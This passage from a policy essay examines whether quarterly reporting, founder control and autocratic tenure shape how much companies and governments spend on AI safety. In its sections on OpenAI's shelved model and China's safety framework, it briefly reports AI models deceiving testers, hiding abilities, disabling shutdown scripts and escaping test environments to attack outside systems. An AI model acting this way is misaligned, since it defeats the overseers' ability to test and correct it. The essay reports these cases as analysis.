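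The survey also asked what a company might do if it seemed likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of executives said it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Executives were also asked about a hypothetical project that would return 16% a year when the company's funds cost 12%. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share.

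The executives were answering hypothetical questions, and only about one in ten of those approached took part. An executive who would cut advertising but never maintenance would still count towards the 80% willing to cut discretionary spending, so that figure doesn't measure willingness to cut safety. But executives had little reason to exaggerate their short-sightedness, and Graham and colleagues think the true figures may be higher.

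Career concerns motivated the executives more than bonuses did. While 77% agreed that managers try to meet targets to protect their reputation outside the company, only 40% agreed that they do it so that employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Besides shortening an executive's time horizon, the threat of dismissal may therefore discourage any investment that would make the company miss a target.

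Having a long career ahead doesn't necessarily make executives less focused on the short term. Among companies with younger chief executives, 59% were willing to delay a valuable project, compared with 46% of those with older ones, though the difference was only weakly significant. Younger executives have more future jobs to lose, so if employers judge them by quarterly results, concern for their long-term careers gives them good reason to focus on the next quarter.

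The survey also provides little evidence that managers are more patient at companies that aren't on the stock market. Of the 46 unlisted companies, 86% were willing to cut discretionary spending, at least as high a share as among listed companies. Companies dominated by insiders were about as willing as others to make such cuts, and more of them would make a moderate sacrifice for smooth profits (27% against 18%). The finance chief of one unlisted company said it had to smooth its profits so that its bank wouldn't worry. An unlisted AI company may similarly have to impress investors to raise its next round of funding.

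Technology companies were especially willing to cut spending, with 90% saying they would. Companies that were losing money were also more willing than others to delay a valuable project (71% compared with 51%). An AI developer with high costs and no profits could therefore be under more pressure than the average company in the survey.

### Would less frequent reports help?

If quarterly reports cause short-sighted decisions, companies should invest more when they report less often. Studies of the United States and Britain have had conflicting results.

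American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) compared changes in investment at companies that had to report more often with those at other companies. The companies that had to report more often cut investment by 1.5% or 1.9% of their total assets, depending on the definition of investment, according to the magazine CFO. This was roughly a sixth to a fifth of their usual investment, which was about 9% of assets each year. Their efficiency and sales growth then declined, which suggests they had given up useful projects and not just wasteful ones.

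Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) found that neither change had much effect on investment. One possible reason is that British companies usually publish annual forecasts and pay less attention to earnings per share, as CFA Institute's *Study Examines the Impact of Reporting Frequency* (2017) notes. Companies without quarterly targets may have little reason to cut investment when they report quarterly.

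The British study is more recent and covers both the introduction and the removal of the rule, so it is probably the better guide to what would happen if the United States relaxed its rules today. But removing a rule may not undo the habits it created. The pressure can also come from investors. *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a related study in which fund managers became more short-sighted when they had to disclose their own investments more often.

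Both studies measure investment in things like buildings and machines, but under accounting rules, spending on safety work can reduce profit sooner. A company that spends $6 billion on computers and expects to use them for six years can spread the cost, so its profit falls by $1 billion a year. If it spends $1 billion on safety researchers' salaries, its profit falls by the full $1 billion straight away. An executive under pressure to raise this quarter's profit would therefore gain far more by cutting the researchers than by cutting the same amount from the computer budget.

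In May, the US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argues that companies and their investors should choose the reporting schedule that suits them, and hopes the change will encourage more companies to go public. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, supports the plan as a way to reduce short-termism.

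The SEC received more than 200,000 comments on the plan, 99% of them opposed, according to the campaign group Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that professional bodies for investment advisers and analysts also objected. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which a group of professors criticise the proposal for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

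Switching to semiannual reporting might not relieve much pressure in any case. Accounting researchers who support the change explain in *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that most companies announce their quarterly earnings in a press release before they file the official report. Share prices react to the announcement and hardly move when the report follows. If companies keep making quarterly announcements because investors want them, analysts will presumably keep forecasting quarterly earnings, and executives will still have targets to meet.

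### Injured workers and nuclear reactors

The most direct evidence on safety comes from workplace injuries. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched official American injury records from 2002 to 2011 with companies' results. They focused on companies that exactly met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, because these were most likely to have strained to do so. About one worker in 24 at these companies suffered an injury or illness in a year, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After allowing for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher at the companies that just met or beat forecasts.

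A rush of orders could produce the same pattern by making people work harder and lifting profits just above the forecast. Caskey and Ozel did find more injuries where workloads had risen, but they also found more where companies had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which a rush of orders doesn't explain. Although they couldn't observe safety budgets directly, the second result is what we would expect if some of the cuts fell on training and supervision.

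The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries cost the employer more in compensation, and where a company did a lot of work for the government, which may refuse contracts to firms with poor safety records. In each case, someone penalizes the company for injuries soon enough for managers to notice. Governments that buy AI systems could create a similar incentive by refusing to buy from developers with poor safety practices.

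Attention from the stock market doesn't always make workplaces more dangerous. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. This may be because analysts prefer to follow well-run companies. If analysts do improve safety, it is probably because injuries are frequent enough for outsiders to count, which they can't do with AI catastrophes that were avoided.

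Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor accident is rare and could do enormous damage. When electricity markets were deregulated from the late 1990s, utilities that had charged state-regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies, which competed to sell the power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest, and found that safety improved after the sales.

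The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai rechecked the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse.

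The likely reason is that safety and profit often go together at a nuclear plant. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) explains that managers who sell power in a competitive market gain by avoiding incidents. At a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts produces $1.2 million of electricity a day, so a ten-day shutdown costs its owner $12 million in sales. The owner therefore has a reason to spend money on preventing shutdowns, even without thinking about a meltdown or the distant future.

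The same incentive should make AI companies fix some faults quickly. Customers will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a task. But other safety work prevents only events that have never happened, such as an AI system hiding its intentions until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Companies have much less profit motive to pay for that work. The nuclear studies measure ordinary incidents, not the risk of a meltdown, so they can't show whether owners neglected the equivalent work at their plants. American reactors also had government inspectors before and after the sales.

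A study of deregulated airlines, railways and British nuclear power also found no widespread safety lapses, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Air and rail travel became safer over the long run. But Bier, one of the researchers, warned that rapid changes in management, staffing and ownership could create hazards. AI companies are changing much faster than electricity companies did.

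### Investors will wait for profits

Short-sighted investors would not have funded the AI boom. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that will take years to pay for themselves, if they ever do. In January 2026, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Its share price rose about 10% the next day, because its sales were also growing quickly. Three months earlier, its shares had fallen 11% after it warned of higher spending and reported a large tax charge.

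Investors will evidently wait if they expect a large enough profit, so the usual complaint that they can't think beyond the next quarter seems wrong about AI. Their willingness to wait doesn't contradict Stein, because they can see a data centre and have some idea of how a company could earn money from it. Safety research may bring in no revenue, and much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares in the company, so a more patient investor could still prefer data centres.

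OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can neglect safety without pressure from the stock market. In July 2023, when it had no listed shares, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. While the team existed, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Covino and colleagues propose a legal minimum of computing power for defensive research, with independent checks, which would directly address this problem.

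### Do secure founders make AI safer?

If job security makes executives patient, founders who control their companies should invest most in AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each, so other shareholders can't remove him. Suppose that at 42 he has a 1% chance of leaving his job each year and a discount rate of 3%. He would then weight a loss ten years away at 0.67, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary chief executive with the same discount rate.

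Elon Musk controls xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was built with money from founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, so it did not have to please outside investors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, though neither runs it day to day.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to limit investors' power in other ways. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares and can choose a majority of the company's directors. A nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business. These bodies are meant to protect each company's purpose even if its leader changes, so they resemble an institutionalised ruling party more than a secure dictator.

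The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on safety. The table gives the overall grades from the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index.

| Company | Who has the deciding power | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust that can choose most directors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where two founders hold about half the votes | C |
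| xAI | Elon Musk | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | D |

*Who controls each AI developer, and its overall safety grade in December 2025.*

The three companies each controlled by a single founder received the lowest grades in the table, the opposite of what we would expect if secure tenure led to more investment in safety. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems, the part of the index most relevant to an AI catastrophe.

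Six companies are too few to prove much, and the grades predate the Hugging Face break-in and developers' responses to it. The index also rewards publishing safety policies and test results, so a founder who paid for good safety work without publishing it would score badly. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, so it is hard to check whether any founder does this.

The founders' beliefs probably also explain both the grades and the forms of control. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over worries about safety, then created a trust to protect that concern. A trust alone would not make a company careful if its founder had never worried about catastrophe. Competition is another possible explanation. Meta and xAI were trying to catch up with the leaders, and in the AI race experiment described earlier, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

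Musk's record suggests that even a secure founder who fears catastrophe may not hold back from building AI. In March 2023, he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and four months later he announced xAI. He may have thought that AI would be safer if he built it himself, but a rival who believed the same about himself would also join the race.

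Nonprofit boards don't always have the power they have on paper either. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The board depended on people who wanted him to stay, much as a dictator depends on his supporters. Altman's position was more secure than the rules implied, so it isn't clear that Zuckerberg has a much longer time horizon than he does.

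Founder control matters even less for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, since executives who had lost their jobs would die in it too.

### Would AI companies slow down?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, for safety reasons. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI has also said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

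OpenAI accepted this delay without a founder in secure control or a promise that rivals would wait. But a deceptive model is also a bad product, and OpenAI had especially strong reasons to avoid another scandal soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Like the owner of a nuclear reactor, it may have been protecting next year's revenue. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a company can delay a release despite commercial pressure, but not how much OpenAI would give up to prevent a danger that customers couldn't see.

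Longer delays cost a company much less if its rivals accept them too. Suppose an AI company discounts its future profits at 10% a year, and safety work delays them all by 75 days. The company loses about 2% of its value if its rivals also wait, but about 12% if it waits alone and permanently loses a tenth of its profits to them. To justify waiting alone, the safety work would have to reduce the risk of a disaster that destroys the company by about 12 percentage points, instead of 2. A secure founder who discounts profits at only 4% would still need a reduction of almost 11 points, because a lower discount rate reduces the loss from delay but not the loss of profits to rivals.

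This may be why company leaders have asked for rules that also bind their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

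On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would rise over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

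Companies lose little by proposing rules until they accept a limit that hurts them. They can even profit, because a large company can afford tests and lawyers that a new competitor can't. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. That is a reasonable worry about rules that companies help to write. But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a strange thing to propose if the only aim is to keep out competitors.

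The fall in AI shares will test how serious these companies are about safety. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI projects would be financed, what they would return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow the construction of data centres. If money becomes scarce, companies will have to show sooner that they can make a profit. Graham and colleagues' survey suggests that companies still losing money would be the most willing to delay work with distant benefits. Safety research would be an obvious choice to delay, unless customers or regulators insisted on it.

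A shortage of funding could also slow AI development by delaying data centres and training runs. That would give safety researchers more time, but companies could speed up again as soon as investors regained confidence.

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that AI companies are proposing limits because they can no longer afford to race. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Nasdaq didn't reach its record until October.

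## What have autocracies and democracies spent on AI safety?

The limits that Amodei and Altman propose would require someone outside the companies to test AI systems. Governments have paid institutes to do this since 2023, and the institutes' budgets allow the most direct check on the argument for the secure dictator. If Olson's reasoning applies to AI, governments whose rulers expect to stay in power would spend a larger share of national income on AI safety than elected governments. Elected leaders about to lose office would spend the least, and a change of government would often end the work.

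The published figures don't fit the idea that secure rulers invest more in AI safety. The largest known budget belongs to a British institute founded by a prime minister who was likely to lose the next election, and the party that beat him kept it. China's government has warned about losing control of AI more consistently than the American government, but it has disclosed little of its spending on prevention.

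### Published budgets

Britain started its AI Security Institute with £100 million, far more than the European Union or the United States gave their equivalents, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The British science and technology department plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), about what it had in 2024/25. CAISI is part of NIST, the government's standards agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million.

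China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), had no budget of its own in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Some state money reaches safety through research grants. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program* describes one scheme from China's natural science foundation, for 10 to 15 AI projects at an average of 2 to 3 million yuan each, or 20 to 45 million yuan in total over two years. Only part of this money is for safety, because the topics include world models and manufacturing as well as the controllability of AI models and their alignment with ethical values.

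The figures for the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore in the table are the ones that officials gave when they set up each body.

| Government | Amount | What it pays for | Yearly amount per million of national income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60m a year | AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £20 | DSIT |
| United States | Up to $10m | CAISI, 2026 | $0.32 | Roll Call |
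| European Union | €46.5m | Setting up the AI Office, 2024 | One-off | EU officials |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | AI Safety Institute, from 2024 | C$3 | Canadian government |
| Japan | – | AI Safety Institute, from 2024 | – | – |
| Australia | A$29.9m | AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 | – | Australian government |
| China | 20–45m yuan over two years | One scheme of AI research grants, partly for safety, 2025–26 | Below 0.2 yuan | NYU Shanghai |
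| Singapore | S$50m | Digital Trust Centre, 2022, which became the safety institute in 2024 | S$13, if spread over five years | Singapore government |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – | – |

*Public money for AI safety institutes and research. A dash marks a missing figure, not zero spending.*

Relative to national income, Britain gives its institute about sixty times as much as the United States gives CAISI. Both countries replace their leaders often, so time horizons can't explain a gap that large.

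Jones's model suggested that spending at least 1% of national output on AI safety was worthwhile under most assumptions. For Britain that would be about £30 billion a year, 500 times the institute's budget. Governments spend far more on developing and adopting AI than on making it safe. The institute's £240 million over four years is part of a £2 billion plan to expand the use of AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and UKRI, the main British research funder, has committed another £1.6 billion to AI over a similar period. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a pledge 500 times CAISI's budget for 2026.

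The amounts are only roughly comparable. They leave out safety research that universities, armies and other agencies fund. The EU's AI Office also enforces the law and promotes AI, and Singapore set up its centre to work on privacy and other kinds of digital trust before it took on AI safety. International rankings don't solve this problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, assesses countries partly on whether the government has a dedicated fund for AI safety research, so a fund of £1 million would meet that criterion as fully as one of £100 million.

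The comparison also depends heavily on Britain. Without it, Singapore, which the same party has governed since independence, has the highest rate in the table.

### A British institute that outlived its founder

Rishi Sunak's government announced the £100 million in April 2023, when his party was well behind Labour in the polls. That November, when Labour led by about twenty points, the government turned its AI taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute. Labour won the election in July 2024.

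A leader in Sunak's position should have had little selfish reason to spend money on AI safety. If he gave himself a one-in-five chance of winning, then at a discount rate of 3% he would have given the loss of office benefits three years later a weight of about 0.18, a quarter of the weight the entrenched ruler would give it.

He may have wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI, or to be remembered for something. He may also have feared an AI catastrophe as a private citizen would, in which case losing office hardly mattered. After leaving office, he became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity, so the assumption that a leader's stake ends with the job doesn't fit him well. He may also have wanted to commit his successors, the motive Harstad describes, but an institute is a weak commitment because the next government can close it.

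Britain's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This probably brought its work closer to preventing catastrophe, even though its name no longer includes "safety".

The money has lasted too, but it isn't growing. DSIT describes the £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations". If inflation runs at 2%, the institute will be able to buy about 16% less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, even though it has to test more capable systems every year. Over the same period, the budget of ARIA, an agency for speculative research, is due to rise from £184 million to £400 million. The Met Office, whose forecasts voters can check every morning, will get about six times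 as much as the institute over the four years.

Still, the plan runs until March 2030, and the next general election is due by August 2029. An elected government has therefore set aside AI safety money for a year when it may no longer be in power. DSIT calls its figures a guide and keeps the right to move money between programmes, so a new government could legally cut the institute's funding.

Some of this money has paid for tests that could reveal a loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at the institute. British taxpayers funded this test, which gave a warning at least as useful to China as to Britain.

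### The American institute changes its purpose

The change of president in January 2025 did more damage to American AI safety policy than the British election did to Britain's. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most advanced AI systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A speaker quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the new administration's initial approach was to "dismiss AI safety entirely".

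Biden's AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration also wanted to shrink its parent agency, NIST, whose 2026 budget request was for $832 million, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress instead raised NIST's total from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, although nearly all of the increase was for projects that individual members had requested. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, $55 million of that total was for AI research, including $10 million for CAISI.

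The new president therefore changed the institute's purpose but not its funding. The 2027 request would raise its budget by $17 million while cutting NIST as a whole. But Gates and Szakal list the first purpose of the increase as speeding up American innovation and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would also pay to test whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and to study the most advanced Chinese models. Testing whether AI can help with weapons counts as AI safety investment, but promoting American products abroad doesn't. The request doesn't divide the $28 million between them, so the amount for safety is less than $28 million.

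For scale, NIST's request for the same year includes $7.7 million for heating and ventilation projects.

Congress may make CAISI more permanent. In June 2026, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, more than three years after Trump's term ends. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. According to Roll Call, he then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. Jacobs's second condition for long-term policy, a predictable benefit, was not met.

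Congress is still negotiating the 2027 budget, and a temporary budget expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Turnover also makes it harder for the United States to negotiate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreements between American and Chinese leaders may fail partly because the senior American officials who would carry them out change every four years. A government that keeps the same officials for a decade has an advantage here, but China didn't use it to start talks on AI safety. The speaker in ChinaTalk recalls that Biden's officials pushed to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda and that China at first gave them "a cold shoulder", partly because of American export controls.

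### China's warnings

China is the most important test case among the autocracies because it builds advanced AI and has an entrenched leader. Xi Jinping is 73, has led the country since 2012 and had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018. His party has governed since 1949, so both he and the party have reason to think beyond the next few years.

Chinese officials have described loss of control more clearly each year. In September 2024, an official AI safety framework said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that the second edition, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles.

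TC260, a committee that sets national cybersecurity standards, released the third edition on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also describes cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test to attack real outside systems for a better score. The last of these closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

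Senior Chinese leaders have also discussed AI safety. One of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. That April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018. The meeting covered both development and safety, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. In July 2026, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

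This is better evidence of concern than joining an international panel, because officials in a dictatorship take their priorities from what the leader says. Some of it also costs companies money. Guidelines that the internet regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect improper behaviour, block it and recover from it. That work doesn't appear in a government budget, so if China gets most of its safety work by ordering companies to do it, public spending understates its effort. The same is true of the EU, whose AI Act puts duties on developers.

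But the warnings are weak evidence that Xi's long horizon prompted them. The regime may be more worried about near-term threats to itself. The day before the committee released the third framework, the minister of state security wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The framework also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks, but its first priority is promoting AI innovation. China's leaders evidently want both innovation and safety, and endorsing both in an official text doesn't show what they would give up for safety.

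In late 2025, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank accepted that humans could lose control of very advanced AI but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This suggests that distant dangers still get lower priority in China, even though an adviser to a patient ruler should be less inclined to discount them than an adviser to an American president would be. However, the think tank doesn't speak for Xi, and the official warnings of 2026 are much more urgent.

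### How much of China's effort prevents catastrophe?

CnAISDA shows that statements about AI safety don't always come with funding. Leading Chinese institutions launched it in Paris in February 2025, and its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence. Its leaders include a former deputy foreign minister and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. But when AI Frontiers examined it later that year, it had no budget, dedicated staff or Chinese-language website, and it served mainly as a channel for talking to foreigners about AI safety.

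Safety work went on despite the missing budget. Like Canada's and France's institutes, the association is a network of existing bodies, and its members have their own budgets. One member, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI and used software from the British institute to test Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities. According to AI Frontiers, however, China's safety work is much less mature than America's, and the government gives it lower priority than AI development and economic growth.

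Researchers have complained about funding for AI safety for some time. Sixth Tone reported, apparently in early 2024, that Concordia AI believed China had yet to make a major state investment in AI safety research, although the government had just announced a grant programme for the safety of generative AI. That may have since changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed AI safety funding among the topics of its brief of 15 October 2026.

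Any estimate of Chinese spending would also have to separate money for controlling political content from money for preventing catastrophe, which is hard to do from official documents. The third framework lists both producing illegal information and deceiving testers as technical risks of models. It also covers discrimination, leaks of personal data and foreign export controls on chips. If a ministry announced 500 million yuan to carry out the framework, the money could go to any of these.

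CAICT, a state think tank, runs tests that raise the same problem. They assess the "safety" of what AI models write, which covers gender bias, violence and "public order and morality", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* points out that China's first national standards on AI security also cover current harms but not the dangers of more advanced systems. At least until 2026, most of the Chinese government's spending on AI "safety" seems likely to have gone to problems other than catastrophe.

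Democracies have a milder version of this problem. The British institute's early work also covered bias, and CAISI's budget includes commercial promotion. But outsiders can find out what those budgets are for and complain.

### The Gulf monarchies and Singapore

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates should fit Olson's argument very well. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, already runs his country, and at 41 he could rule for another forty years. The Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, is 65, but he has made his eldest son crown prince of Abu Dhabi, so he has an heir to plan for. Both men can also spend billions without parliamentary approval.

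The rulers of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have spent mostly on building more AI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with the crown prince as its chairman. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX is a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024, its members included Kenya but not Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

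The Abu Dhabi company G42 published a policy in February 2025 on how it would handle dangerous abilities in its AI models. Its chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, so the policy may reflect the ruling family's wishes. But it is a company policy and has no public budget.

Patient rulers may spend this way because most of the benefits of AI would come sooner than a catastrophe. Lack of ability is at least as good an explanation, since both countries depend on American chips and largely on foreign models. A ruler could still use his investments to demand outside testing, or pay for research that anyone can use. Published spending on either would be some of the best evidence that Olson's theory applies to AI, because few rulers have longer time horizons.

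Singapore has a much stronger record, which fits the earlier findings about ruling parties better than the case for a secure dictator. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959. In May 2024 it replaced its prime minister without losing power, and that month the government made the Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute. If the centre's S$50 million covers five years, Singapore spends about forty times as much on its institute, relative to national income, as the United States does.

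Part of that money went on privacy and other digital technology, so the true ratio is smaller. Singapore is also rich and well run, and its economy is small enough that one modest centre looks large beside it. A research team of useful size costs about the same there as in Canada, whose economy is about four times as large. Canada's institute has roughly the same yearly budget as Singapore's centre, so much of the difference between their spending rates comes from the size of their economies.

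### What could secrecy hide?

China could spend the same share of national income on AI safety as Britain does without anyone abroad noticing. In an economy of 140 trillion yuan, that share would be about 2.8 billion yuan a year. This is less than a thousandth of the more than 3.6 trillion yuan China spends each year on research and development, and a few state laboratories could absorb it.

The grant scheme in the table comes to less than 1% of that amount each year, even if every project in it was about safety. But it is only one of many schemes, so it isn't China's total.

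A government's secrecy about its AI safety spending is weak evidence that it spends little. Publishing a large safety budget would help convince a rival that a government, especially a dictatorship, is serious about holding back from an AI race. If China were spending billions on preventing loss of control, its diplomats would have good reason to mention it. But a detailed budget could reveal how advanced China's military AI is, and Chinese ministries withhold many harmless figures too.

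Differences between the countries matter as much as the missing figures. The American government can leave much of the testing to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far larger budgets than CAISI. Britain has few leading developers of its own to rely on or worry about offending. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Britain did not expect to match the United States or China in building AI models. Safety testing gave it influence over a technology that other countries control. Jones's model implies that a smaller country should spend a smaller share of its income on safety, and Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. Britain nevertheless spends much more, which suggests it was buying influence as well as protection.

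The budgets would support Olson if autocracies with more secure rulers spent more on AI safety, with the Gulf monarchies near the top and rulers who fear a coup near the bottom. The money would also have to go towards dangers that are still years away. Only Singapore's spending somewhat fits this pattern, and Singapore is governed by a party with a planned succession. For the individual rulers who most resemble Olson's secure bandit, the public record shows plenty of AI investment and some serious warnings, but no safety budget that could be compared with Britain's £60 million.
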